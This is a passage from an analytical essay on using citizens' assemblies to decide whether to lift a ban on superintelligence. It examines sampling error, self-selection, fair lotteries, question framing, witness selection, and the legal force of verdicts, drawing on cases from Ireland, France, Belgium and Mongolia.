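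Reconsidering the question often means each refusal does less harm, but it also gives supporters more chances that random selection will produce a body that favors permission. If 55% of the public would refuse every time, and a new body of 99 voted by simple majority each year, there would be a 58% chance that at least one body would grant permission within five years. A law that allowed frequent attempts would need a higher threshold for each one.

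Spada and Peixoto object that supermajority rules favour the status quo and push members towards the least controversial proposals. Supporters of a ban would consider the bias towards the status quo an advantage if a ban were already in force. But if companies were free to build superintelligence, an 80% rule for imposing a ban would protect the companies. Requiring a supermajority to permit superintelligence, whatever the law says when the assembly meets, would be more consistent.

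### When members influence one another

The calculations so far treat members as if each had answered a survey alone. Spada and Peixoto point out that once people deliberate, their opinions are no longer independent. A persuasive member or a badly run session can shift a whole group's opinion, and a second group drawn from the same population might shift the other way.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*, a paper on surveys that sample people in clusters, gives it as

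1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike people in the same group are than people in different groups. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide as much information.

Suppose 99 members sit at 11 tables of nine, and the correlation between the views of members at the same table (ρ) is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.8, so the assembly is as informative as 55 independent people. Its margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 13, and its chance of wrongly granting permission when 55% of the public would refuse rises from 16% to 23%.

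That is optimistic, because people at different tables hear the same experts and meet in plenary. If the whole assembly is one group, m is 99, and a ρ of only 0.05 makes the design effect 5.9. The 99 members are equivalent to about 17 independent people, which is little better than a consensus conference. Ruth's 70–30 vote would also look much less decisive, because an evenly split country would produce a vote at least that lopsided for permission about 5% of the time.

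Nobody can calculate ρ from a single assembly, since there is no other group to compare it with. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, but its examples are groups of students, so that range is only a rough guide for citizens' assemblies.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, linked transcripts to surveys from an online event in which 617 people discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal tended to shift further towards it. The pattern also held, more weakly, for people who said nothing on the subject. It was stronger in groups that gave better reasons, so some of this influence may be the kind deliberation is meant to have. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the discussion caused the shift.

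*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin, offers more reassuring evidence from 21 deliberative polls, covering changes in small groups' opinions on 139 issues. Members' views grew closer together in 59.5% of the cases, but on average only very slightly. Groups did not generally become more extreme or move towards the views of their richer or better-educated members.

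This doesn't show that ρ is close to zero. If everyone in one group became ten points more favourable to superintelligence and everyone in another ten points less, the members of each group would be no more alike than before, but the two groups would disagree more. Deliberative polls also ask for private answers, whereas an assembly with the power to authorize superintelligence would have to make a collective decision. Luskin and colleagues warn that seeking a collective decision may encourage members to join an emerging majority. The assembly could at least vote by secret ballot and avoid shows of hands during deliberation.

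### Who accepts an invitation

Spada and Peixoto put the median acceptance rate at 4% across the 343 mini-publics in the OECD database that have a usable rate, and nine in ten were below 11%. Almost 30% volunteered for the Korean panel on nuclear reactors, but organizers count acceptances in different ways. Britain's 2017 assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so its organizers could report a rate of either 55% or 23%.

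Low acceptance does harm only if people's reasons for declining are related to their opinions. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes them as heavily self-selected by ideology too. Research cited by Spada and Peixoto found that people stay away because they dislike public meetings, feel unable to contribute, are busy, or think the exercise will change nothing. Someone who believes that technology companies always get their way might decline for the last reason, and might well have voted against authorizing superintelligence.

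A small difference in people's willingness to take part can reverse the result. Suppose that, after deliberating, 55% of the public would refuse permission and 45% would approve. If 3.5% of the first group and 4.5% of the second accept an invitation, 51% of the volunteers would be in favour. Drawing 501 or 5,000 members from these volunteers would measure their views more precisely, but it would not remove the bias.

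Organizers can pay members, cover childcare and make it clear that the verdict counts. They could also leave superintelligence out of the first invitation letter, though people would still learn the subject before they agreed to serve. Compulsory service would go further, but Spada and Peixoto cite evidence that even American juries, where service is a legal duty, overrepresent white, older and educated people.

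An unrepresentative body would also have trouble persuading outsiders. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a survey experiment with 1,308 people in which involving a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate. Minor biases in its membership substantially reduced this gain, and larger ones could eliminate it.

### Quotas and fair lotteries

Some groups accept invitations more often than others, so organizers usually stratify the selection, in practice by setting quotas for the members they draw from the volunteers. For example, a body of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

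Quotas conflict with giving everyone an equal chance of serving. If few people without degrees volunteer, each of them needs a better chance than a graduate for the assembly to match the population. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) found that a widely used older program made volunteers' chances much more unequal than the quotas required. The program added members one at a time and tried to avoid choices that would break a quota later, which left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection.

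Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, chooses among whole panels instead of individuals. It assigns probabilities to panels that satisfy the quotas so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Listing every possible panel would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest probabilities for them, and keeps adding panels until no other panel could make the selection fairer. It then uses those probabilities to draw one panel at random.

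Flanigan and colleagues compared the two programs on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, whereas LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. For an assembly in Michigan, they turned the result into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, and lottery machines drew the winning three-digit number in a live broadcast. Each volunteer could check how many of the panels included them. A draw like this would make it harder for either side to claim that an assembly on superintelligence was rigged.

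Other definitions of a fair draw are also defensible. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes spreading the probability as widely as possible over all the panels that meet the quotas. A law should name the algorithm before anyone volunteers, so that nobody can choose between methods after seeing the pool.

Someone must also choose the quotas. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a British panel whose organizers balanced members' political views and concern about climate change as well as their age, gender and ethnicity. It says that few assemblies select members by political views and that this has led to political imbalance. For superintelligence, a quota on attitudes to AI would be at least as useful as one on age. But an enthusiast could pretend to be worried to get a scarce place, and organizers would need a good survey to know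 how many worried people to include.

Quotas on separate traits also don't guarantee that combinations of those traits are represented. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a body can have the right number of women and of young people but no young women. Spada and Peixoto calculate that four traits with five equal categories each, plus gender, produce 1,250 combinations, so an assembly would need 1,250 members to include one person of each kind.

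Quotas and fairer selection algorithms such as LEXIMIN can't correct for traits that nobody measures. LEXIMIN is fair to the people in the volunteer pool, but it can't make them resemble the people who didn't respond to the invitation. If graduates who volunteer trust institutions more than graduates who don't, a panel with the right number of graduates will still tend to have too many who trust institutions. Even a perfectly fair draw also can't stop members from influencing one another once they meet.

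### Running several assemblies at once

A government could put the same question to several separate assemblies and see whether they reach the same verdict. Spada and Peixoto think this is the only way to begin to justify the claim that a mini-public speaks for the population. They know of no design that has combined independent bodies this way, although the American forum on human enhancement had panels at six sites.

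Separate assemblies would make much better use of the same number of people. If ρ is 0.05, five bodies of 99 are worth about 84 independent people, while one body of 495 is worth about 19, barely more than a single body of 99.

Suppose permission required a majority in at least four of the five assemblies. If 55% of the public would refuse, the assemblies would wrongly grant permission about 5% of the time. If 60% would approve, they would grant it about 73% of the time. A single body of 495 with a two-thirds rule would wrongly grant permission about 3% of the time in the first case, but would grant it only 28% of the time in the second. For a government worried about both wrongly granting and wrongly refusing permission, the five assemblies are clearly better, as long as they are independent.

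To keep the groups independent, organizers would have to recruit one large sample, divide it at random, and prevent the groups from learning one another's results until all had voted. That would be difficult over months of hearings on a subject constantly in the news. A frightening accident halfway through might shift opinion in all five groups in the same direction, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seemed.

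Verdicts that came with conditions would also be hard to combine. One assembly might permit superintelligence under public ownership and another only under international inspection, and counting these as two votes for the same thing would be misleading. A first assembly could draft the terms, and five new ones could then vote on the same text. This would give the later members less freedom but make their votes comparable.

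Spada and Peixoto have doubts about the whole approach. It would be expensive, and they worry that it assumes deliberation should produce the same answer from any group of citizens. They would rather defend mini-publics as a way to include people whom other institutions leave out, or to stop organized interests from dominating a decision. Those aims would be enough to justify an advisory panel, but they would be a poor basis for authorizing superintelligence, because a panel that didn't claim to reflect the public's judgment could hardly supply "strong public buy-in".

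If three assemblies voted to permit superintelligence and two voted against, a government would have good reason to keep the ban, since the answer evidently depended on who took part. Five votes for permission would be more persuasive, but the assemblies would still share any bias in who accepted the invitation. If all five had heard the same experts, they could also have made the same mistake.

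## Who sets the question and chooses the experts?

Whoever convenes an assembly can steer its verdict, even if a fair lottery chose its members. Suppose the government of Ruth's country wants permission to build superintelligence and convenes the assembly itself. It can ask how to build superintelligence safely instead of whether to build it, and leave refusal off the list of options. It can give new medicines thirty pages in the briefing book and extinction two. It can invite a famous enthusiast and a dull critic, and let the enthusiast speak last. Its facilitators can rush the discussion when someone suggests stopping, and its staff can draft the recommendations that members vote on. A government that wanted a refusal could use the same methods to get one.

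How much of this a convener controls depends on the kind of mini-public.

| Decision | Danish consensus conference | Irish assembly | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Board of Technology | Parliament | Sponsor and organizers |
| Detailed questions | Panel | Organizers, with advice from some members | Organizers write the questionnaire; participants write questions for the experts |
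| Witnesses | Panel chooses from candidates the organizers find | Organizers, with suggestions from some members | Organizers |
| Final text | Panel writes it | Members vote on wording that lawyers help to draft | Organizers report changes in individual answers |

Danish panels had the most control once the Board had chosen the subject. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021) report in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* that a small group of members in Ireland commented on the timetable and the proposed witnesses. They think this saves time but gives some members more say than others. Participants in a deliberative poll have the least control, because the organizers can't change the questionnaire once the poll has begun. A participant who thinks the questionnaire misses the point can tell the experts, but her complaint won't appear in the results.

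### What Britain's climate assembly left out

In 2020, six committees of the House of Commons asked the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK how the country should meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The target was already law, so it made sense to ask only about the means. Asking an assembly how to build superintelligence would also limit it to the means, but whoever set the question would have decided that it should be built before the members met.

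The committees also told the organizers which topics to drop if time ran short, including freight transport and the emissions from making imported goods. Elstub and colleagues surveyed members, interviewed 28 of them and observed the sessions. Some members asked why nobody had covered freight. The lead facilitators often blamed such gaps on a lack of time. Time was short, but the committees had decided beforehand which topics to drop.

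To cover more ground, the organizers divided the members at random into three groups, each studying a different part of the subject. After the first weekend, when everyone had worked together, 77% of members felt they had influenced the decisions at least quite a lot. After the third weekend, which they spent in their groups, only 29% did. The share who agreed with the decisions fell much less, from 82% to 73%, and the average change in agreement was small enough to be due to chance. Members can evidently accept decisions they don't feel they influenced, so high satisfaction in a survey is weak evidence that nobody steered them.

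The assembly's expert advisers wrote a set of possible futures for members to vote on. One member refused to take part in the first vote because, he said, "I didn't own what was being asked of me." Dividing members into groups also weakened the assembly's influence. A civil servant who briefed ministers found it hard to persuade them to take a recommendation seriously when only 36 or 37 people had voted on it.

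Elstub and colleagues recommend that the convener choose a broad subject and that the members choose their priorities within it once they have learned the basics. They admit that members might spend too long choosing or drift to topics the government couldn't use. An assembly with the power to lift a ban would need to keep the central question fixed, because nobody could apply an answer to a different question. But its members could still decide whether to spend their second weekend on medicine, jobs or the risk of extinction.

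### Three ways to ask about superintelligence

Regulators can ask "Do we need this?", "What would be safest?" or "What would be safe enough?" Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, observes that these questions can produce radically different answers. He adds that regulators routinely ask whether a new product is no worse than the worst one already in use, which is a much less demanding question.

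Suppose that after months of hearings, 30 of the 100 members of Ruth's assembly think superintelligence should never exist. Another 40 would permit it only if developers could prove they can control it, which nobody can do yet. The last 30 would permit it now, with some regulation. The assembly's decision then depends on which question the government asks.

| Question | What it takes for granted | Likely result |
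|---|---|---|
| On what conditions may companies build superintelligence? | That some conditions would be enough, and that companies should be the builders | 70 members propose conditions and 30 object |
| Should the ban stay until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe? | That safety is the only objection, and that scientists should decide when the ban ends | 70 to 30 for keeping the ban |
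| Should our country build superintelligence before a rival does? | That a rival will build it, and that no treaty could prevent this | 55 to 45 for building, if 25 of the cautious 40 fear the rival more |

The government could present the first result as conditional permission, the second as a refusal and the third as permission, although no member's opinion changes between rows. After asking the second question, the government could also claim later that the 30 members who want a permanent ban had agreed to lift it once scientists were satisfied.

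A fairer version of the question would be whether the law should ever allow superintelligence and, if so, what conditions would have to be met first. The words "if any" in the question put to South Australia's nuclear jury similarly allowed jurors to say no.

Members can sometimes correct a badly framed choice, as Ireland's assembly on gender equality did with the clause on care. But those members disliked the wording of an answer, and poor wording is easier to notice than an option nobody has mentioned.

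The British study doesn't show how many votes a different question would have changed, because every member answered the same one. A government that ran several assemblies at once could find out by giving them the same evidence and randomly varying the wording of the question. If the verdict changed with the wording, the government would have little reason to treat it as permission.

### Opening up and closing down

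An assembly could also describe the options instead of choosing one. Stirling argues in *Opening up or closing down?* that both expert analysis and public participation can open up the wider debate about a technology or close it down. A process closes down debate when it ends in a single recommendation that a government can cite as settling the matter, and opens it up when it sets out several courses of action and the values and assumptions that favour each.

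The options for superintelligence might include a permanent ban, an international project, and less capable systems that do only medical research. Daniel, who wants a cure for his disease, may not need superintelligence if one of these medical systems could find it. He would not learn this from an assembly that considered only whether to permit superintelligence.

Stirling prefers opening up, partly because societies find it hard to leave a technological path once they have taken it. Like Horst and Irwin, he thinks that a search for consensus can suppress political disagreement. But an assembly can't lift a ban by listing options. *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008) distinguishes appraising a technology from committing to it, and an assembly could do these in turn. It could publish the options and the case for each, give outsiders several months to reply, and only then vote. Ruth would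 at least have a chance to point out an option the assembly had missed.

### Finding witnesses

The evidence participants hear may matter even more than the question. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that found the information participants receive influences their opinions more than anything else in the process. The paper examines three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms, with 47 members in total, and draws on interviews with all seven witnesses. Each jury heard two supporters, two opponents and one witness who was supposed to be neutral.

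The organizers approached 25 people to find the seven witnesses, and had to recruit one of them from the board that was choosing the witnesses. Every witness in favour of wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. Jurors found the neutral witness helpful, but both jurors and other witnesses doubted that he was neutral.

These problems would probably be worse for superintelligence. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI are employed by companies that want to build it, and their employers may forbid them to discuss unpublished results. Academics and former employees can speak more freely but may not know what the newest systems can do. An assembly should hear witnesses from the industry, with their financial interests disclosed, because they are among the best informed, but it should not rely on them for the introductory talk.

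It might struggle to find anyone else to give that talk. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will seem alarmist to one who puts it at one in a million, and each may consider the other unfit to introduce the subject. Two introductions by people who disagree would be more honest than one by a speaker whom half the experts distrust. Fishkin has found that participants feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that experts disagree.

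Every wind farm witness whom Roberts and colleagues interviewed disliked the usual debate between two sides, mostly because complex issues have more than two. One opponent of superintelligence may think it will arrive within five years and kill everyone, while another may think it is decades away and that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. If the organizers put them on the same team, each would spend part of the time refuting the other. The organizers would do better to hold separate sessions on how soon superintelligence might arrive, whether people could control it and who would benefit, and to choose witnesses who disagree about each question.

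Organizers can also favour one side through the timetable. At a British climate summit in 2007, the government's speaker had 20 minutes. Speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five minutes each, and nobody presented an opposing case.

Some of the Scottish witnesses made claims they couldn't support, and all of them considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' unreliable. The organizers had asked to see their slides in advance, but none sent any. Three witnesses later suggested that organizers should screen evidence, which would keep out some errors but also let organizers suppress a claim that was merely unpopular. Roberts and colleagues prefer publishing recordings or transcripts so that outside experts can check the evidence. This would help an assembly on superintelligence only if the organizers left time for corrections before the vote.

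### Letting members call witnesses

Roberts and colleagues rank five ways to choose witnesses by how much control they give members. The worst is for the body that commissioned the event to recommend them, and the best is for members to decide for themselves whom to approach. South Australia's nuclear jury came close to the best. The jurors chose from 200 candidates, 160 suggested by a group of stakeholders and 40 added by the jurors themselves. Supporters of the waste dump would therefore have found it hard to blame the jury's rejection of it on witnesses chosen by the government.

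However, people new to a subject may not know whom to ask, and may choose witnesses who share their opinions. Organizers can reduce both problems by arranging the first sessions themselves and letting members choose later witnesses once they know what is in dispute. For superintelligence, members would also need the power to compel attendance, because a company could decline an invitation to its head of safety.

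### Who would oversee the organizers?

An independent board could approve the briefing book and the list of witnesses, but someone has to appoint the board. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) reports that there is no detailed, public account of how organizers choose experts or the people who oversee them. Parliament commissioned Climate Assembly UK and also helped to choose its advisers, since specialists in Parliament's science office proposed the members of both advisory panels.

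Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a proposal to fund a group of experts who would commission public deliberations on AI. This would take commissioning away from governments and companies, but experts would then set the agenda. The professionals who run such events can also acquire too much power. Chilvers (2008) interviewed British practitioners and warned, based on their experience, of a "technocracy of participation". At the Scottish juries, two organizers acted as information officers, who answered questions and sometimes challenged a consensus that jurors had reached too easily. Roberts and colleagues thought this useful but risky, because the officers could have pushed the jurors towards a conclusion.

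Supporters and opponents of developing superintelligence could appoint equal numbers of board members, with neither side able to exclude a witness on its own. That would make it harder to hide a strong argument from the assembly. The board would still leave out people who belong to neither side, such as someone who would accept superintelligence only under public ownership, so the assembly's members should be able to overrule it.

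### Dividing the work with specialists

An assembly could leave some technical disputes to specialists. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, the Effective Altruism Forum post from August 2026, recommends assemblies for setting values, including how much risk to accept, and for reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. It would have specialists diagnose technical incidents, because that work is urgent and needs expert knowledge. In an emergency, officials would choose the response within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand. For example, citizens could decide in advance when officials may shut down a data centre, and later judge whether the officials had followed those rules.

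Authorizing superintelligence doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. It depends on how much danger people will accept, which is a question of values, and on how much danger there is, which is closer to diagnosis. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano would have citizens choose the aims of policy and experts determine the means and consequences. Roberts and colleagues object that citizens rightly care about means too, and that the experts would have too much discretion.

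This objection is especially strong for superintelligence. Suppose the assembly would accept a one in 100,000 chance of extinction and leaves specialists to estimate the actual risk. If one specialist says one in ten and another says one in a million, whoever chooses between them decides whether to proceed. Stirling argues that a single figure gives a misleading impression of confidence where there is no firm basis for probabilities.

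Citizens would have to decide how cautious to be when qualified experts disagree this much. They might require that even the more worried experts find the risk acceptable, or they might decide that this gives a few pessimists too much power. Either choice is a value judgment that citizens are entitled to make. Specialists could still do narrower work, such as checking whether a developer ran its safety tests properly.

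### Evidence that members can't publish

Some of the most relevant evidence might be secret. A developer could refuse to reveal how its system works for commercial reasons, and a government could withhold what it knows about a foreign project. Other facts would be dangerous to publish, such as exactly how an AI system had helped testers design a weapon. The Effective Altruism Forum post raises this problem for technical incidents, but it applies equally to a decision to permit superintelligence.

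The government could give all the members security clearance and brief them in private. But background checks would exclude some people and discourage others, so the assembly would resemble the public less. Ruth also couldn't examine the evidence that persuaded the majority. Lafont's complaint about blind deference would then apply fully, because even a diligent outsider couldn't find out whether the majority had good reasons.

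Briefing only a few members would protect secrets better, but the others would have to vote on evidence they hadn't heard. Members of Climate Assembly UK, where nothing was secret, made much the same complaint when they had to rely on summaries from other groups.

A better arrangement would give the secret material to specialists from opposing camps, who would tell the whole assembly in public what they agreed it showed and where they still disagreed. They could usually report that a system had helped design a weapon without explaining how. The members would still have to trust the specialists' judgment, but the specialists would have opposing biases.

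The law would also have to cover developers who refuse to cooperate. It could require members to ignore any safety claim that the specialists hadn't been allowed to check. That rule alone would not be enough, because it would give a developer no reason to disclose evidence that its system was dangerous. The developer should have to hand over all its test results, including the bad ones, before the assembly could vote to lift the ban.

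## Should the verdict bind governments or only advise them?

Suppose a fairly chosen assembly votes 70 to 30 against lifting the ban on superintelligence, but the government wants to go ahead. The law might let the government ignore the vote, require it to respond in parliament or win a referendum first, or forbid it to proceed. Most mini-publics can only advise, but a few governments have promised to follow them or passed laws on how to treat their recommendations.

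### How much power changes hands

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six "Democracy Levels". At L0, the authority, a government or company, decides alone. At L1, it hears the results of a democratic process and interprets them as it likes. At L2, the process produces a decision ready to carry out, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand. At L3, the authority has no veto. At L4, it has also committed to starting such binding processes automatically whenever a stated condition is met. At L5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to use these processes.

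| Legal force | What the government could do if the assembly refused permission | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Go ahead without explanation | L1 |
| Political promise | Go ahead, but break its word | L1 |
| Duty to respond | Go ahead after giving reasons | L1 |
| Legally required deliberation | Go ahead, but not before the assembly has met | L1 |
| Power to trigger a referendum | Go ahead only if voters approve | No close match |
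| Veto | Nothing, unless it changes the law | L3, for refusals only |
| Final decision | Nothing, and it would also have to accept a yes vote | L3, or L4 if the law says when the assembly meets |

Four of the seven arrangements are at L1 because the government keeps the decision, but defying the verdict would be much more awkward under some of them than others. Ovadya and colleagues partly account for this by asking separately whether an authority has committed itself to a result and whether it can legally bind itself. South Korea's president, for example, publicly committed himself to his reactor panel's answer, although it did not legally bind him.

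The levels also imply that a body gains the power to decide before it gains control over when it meets, but governments have sometimes reversed this order. In German-speaking Belgium, citizens choose the subjects but have no power to decide on them. In Mongolia, the law sometimes requires a deliberative poll, but parliament may reject the results.

### Promises in France and Gdańsk

President Emmanuel Macron made an unusually strong promise to France's citizens' convention on the climate. He said he would pass its proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members, drawn by lot, made well over a hundred proposals. Macron rejected a few of them outright, and his ministers and parliament weakened many others.

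Counts of the surviving proposals vary widely. The government included measures it had adopted in part or in modified form, so it could claim to have acted on most of the proposals. Critics counted only proposals adopted intact and found that few had survived. Both methods are defensible for climate policy, because a partly adopted home insulation programme still saves some energy.

Partial adoption would be much worse with superintelligence. Suppose an assembly permits development on ten conditions, one of which is that developers must be able to shut the system down. A government that met only the other nine could claim to have followed 90% of the advice while allowing development that the assembly had not permitted. The law would have to void the permission if any condition was not met.

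The Polish city of Gdańsk has a simpler practice, in which the mayor promises to carry out any recommendation supported by at least 80% of the assembly's members. Because everyone knows the threshold before the vote, the mayor has less room to pick and choose. But this is still a promise by one politician, and it works partly because the subjects are within a mayor's power. A mayor can order better drainage, but a president who promised to stop superintelligence would need the cooperation of a legislature, the courts and probably other countries.

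The mayor also keeps full discretion over proposals that fall short of 80%. If 79% of an assembly on superintelligence wanted to keep a ban, a government that had copied Gdańsk's practice could lift it without breaking its promise. A rule that kept the ban in force unless enough members voted to lift it would avoid this.

### A duty to respond in German-speaking Belgium

On 25 February 2019, the parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, passed a decree setting up a permanent Citizens' Council. Its 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have already served on a citizens' panel. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that any citizen can suggest a topic. The Council picks one, then sets the size and timetable of a temporary panel to study it.

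According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*, politicians in East Belgium have no control over the topics. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* describes how the panel also words its own question and selects its experts. Its members therefore have at least as much control as those of a Danish consensus conference. A government that did not want to discuss superintelligence could not keep it off such a council's agenda.

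The panel presents its recommendations at a public meeting of the relevant parliamentary committee. Clarenne (2023), in *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*, a legal analysis of the decree, notes that parliament must debate the recommendations in public with the panel's members and give a reasoned opinion on them. Parliament does not have to adopt any of them. Carnegie UK says parliament must hold two debates within a year of the panel's report, while Bertelsmann Stiftung says at least three. The Council then monitors what politicians do, so they have to account for their promises to a body that outlasts the panel.

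Carnegie UK credits Ostbelgien's process with easier access to low-income housing, places for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities, and money to attract young people into nursing. In 2022, a panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group asked for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. Other governments restricted phones in schools during the same period without such a panel, so Ostbelgien might have done so anyway.

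A duty to respond would help Ruth if the government overruled an assembly that had refused permission. A written reply would give her the kind of reasons Lafont thinks losers should receive. But a government could meet the duty with a bad reason, such as the claim that a rival country was about to build superintelligence. It could also let companies begin work while parliament was preparing its answer. A law that gave politicians a year to respond would therefore have to keep the ban in force during that year.

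The Paris Citizens' Assembly, a permanent body of residents chosen by lot, can go beyond recommendations by writing a citizens' bill, with help from the city's staff, for the elected council to vote on. The council adopted the first such bill, which was about homelessness. Councillors can still amend or reject a bill, so this falls short of L2, where a decision takes effect by default. But a finished text is harder to misread than a list of aims, and anyone can compare it with what the council passes. Such a text would have made it easier for Irish voters to see how their government had weakened their own assembly's wording on care.

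### Mongolia's compulsory polls

In February 2017, Mongolia's parliament made deliberative polls a required step in changing parts of the constitution. The law requires a poll only for changes to four provisions, among them ones on parliament, the president and the prime minister, although *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the requirement as if it applied to every amendment. If the participants support a change, parliament must consider it but may still reject it. An amendment needs the votes of three quarters of all members.

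The first poll took place in April 2017. The national statistics office interviewed 1,515 randomly chosen people and invited 785 of them to the capital, where 669 completed a weekend of deliberation. Because 85% of those invited took part, self-selection could have biased the sample far less than in most mini-publics. *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017) reports how opinions changed. Gombojav Zandanshatar is the member of parliament who proposed the law on deliberative polling.

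| Proposal | Support before | Support after | In the 2019 amendments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second chamber of parliament | 61% | 30% | No |
| A president chosen by politicians instead of voters | 36% | 33% | No |
| A single six-year term for the president | 61.5% | 41% | Yes |
| A prime minister free to appoint and dismiss ministers | 57% | 73% | Yes |

Fishkin and Zandanshatar argue that the poll had a major impact because it seemed to have eliminated the first two proposals, each backed mainly by members of one of the two big parties. Neither proposal became law, but parliament did adopt the single presidential term, which most participants opposed by the end of the weekend. Parliament can thus disregard a clear answer even when the law requires the deliberation that produced it.

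The poll also doesn't deserve all the credit where parliament agreed with it. *Mongolia's Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms* (Odonkhuu, 2020) describes two more years of bargaining, during which 327,375 citizens commented on a draft and civil society groups campaigned against the president's proposals. The opposition Democratic Party still asked for an indirectly elected president in 2019, so it evidently didn't feel bound by the poll. The ruling party also planned a referendum on the amendments, but the president vetoed it and parliament accepted his veto.

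Odonkhuu (2017), a Mongolian professor of law, had already criticized the poll itself in *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*. He objected that the ruling party had chosen all the themes and appointed every member of the council in charge, and he called some questions leading and the briefing booklet unbalanced. Fishkin and Zandanshatar answered that two of the questions he quoted weren't in the questionnaire, that the booklet set out arguments for and against each proposal side by side, and that groups from several parties had worked on the agenda. Their answer on the questions is convincing. But an agenda the parties agree on can still leave out options that none of them likes.

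In August 2022 Mongolia's parliament changed the constitution without a new deliberative poll. The 2019 amendments had allowed only the prime minister and up to four other ministers to keep their seats in parliament. The Constitutional Court struck down this limit on 15 August. On 24 August parliament created a special procedure for constitutional changes that follow a court ruling, and the next day it deleted the limit. Odonkhuu, in *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?*, reports that the prime minister then enlarged his cabinet to 20 ministers, 14 of whom also sat in parliament. A government that found a citizens' assembly inconvenient could similarly rewrite the procedure instead of defying the verdict.

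For the second poll, in February 2023, 795 citizens met in the parliament building. According to Odonkhuu, most opposed frequent changes to the constitution and wanted parliament to pass the laws that the 2019 amendments still needed. But on 31 May parliament amended the constitution again, enlarging itself from 76 members to 126 and introducing a partly proportional voting system.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab says the poll provided a clear basis for this, since 82% of participants with an opinion supported a larger parliament and 71% a mixed voting system. Odonkhuu replies that the first question was about strengthening parliament's capacity to represent citizens. People who agreed with it might have wanted more women in parliament, or less money in politics. He adds that parliament could have introduced the voting system by ordinary law. If he is right about the first question,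 the authorities read a general wish as permission for a specific change. A government could do the same with a poll in which citizens said they wanted "the benefits of advanced AI".

The State Great Khural's *Amendment to the Constitution of Mongolia* (2023) changed Article 21, which is not one of the four provisions for which the law requires a poll. Parliament therefore seems to have consulted citizens by choice on the change it most wanted. A law on superintelligence would need to define broadly which decisions require an assembly's approval. Otherwise, a government could call its project something else and proceed without that approval.

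### What a constitution may forbid

In Belgium, the founders of the Ostbelgien model wanted to give the panels as much weight as they legally could, but concluded that the constitution ruled out decision-making power. Clarenne explains that Article 33 requires everyone who exercises public power to do so as the constitution lays down, and that the constitution gives unelected citizens no part in lawmaking. Lawyers also read Article 42 as forbidding an imperative mandate, an instruction that elected members must obey. Parliament therefore can't give citizens a binding right to introduce, amend or vote on laws, and can't promise in advance to do what a panel decides.

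Even requiring parliament to respond may be unconstitutional in Belgium. In 2020 the Council of State, which advises Belgian parliaments on whether draft laws are constitutional, examined a similar proposal from Wallonia. It found that the proposal did not create a new way of exercising power, partly because the citizens could only make recommendations and partly because parliament would not have to consider them. In Ostbelgien, parliament does have to debate the recommendations and reply. The founders of the Ostbelgien project had avoided asking the Council for its opinion because they feared it would destroy the project. Clarenne thinks the Ostbelgien decree is defensible, since parliament remains free to reject every recommendation, but considers the question unsettled.

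In 1985 the Council objected to consulting the whole population, even when the result would not be binding. It reasoned that members of parliament would feel obliged to follow the result because it expressed the will of the people. Clarenne replies that this objection does not apply to a citizens' panel, because a panel is only a sample and nobody can claim that it speaks for the nation. This argument may protect advisory panels from constitutional challenge, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a panel to authorize superintelligence on the nation's behalf.

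Other constitutions may be more permissive, and any country could amend its own. A legislature might also try to bind the executive instead of itself. It could pass a law barring ministers from licensing superintelligence without an assembly's consent, and keep the right to repeal it. The assembly's decisions would then not bind elected members. But Clarenne expects the Belgian Council of State to treat new duties on the government much as it treats duties on parliament, so even this design might fail in Belgium.

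### Arguments for and against binding force

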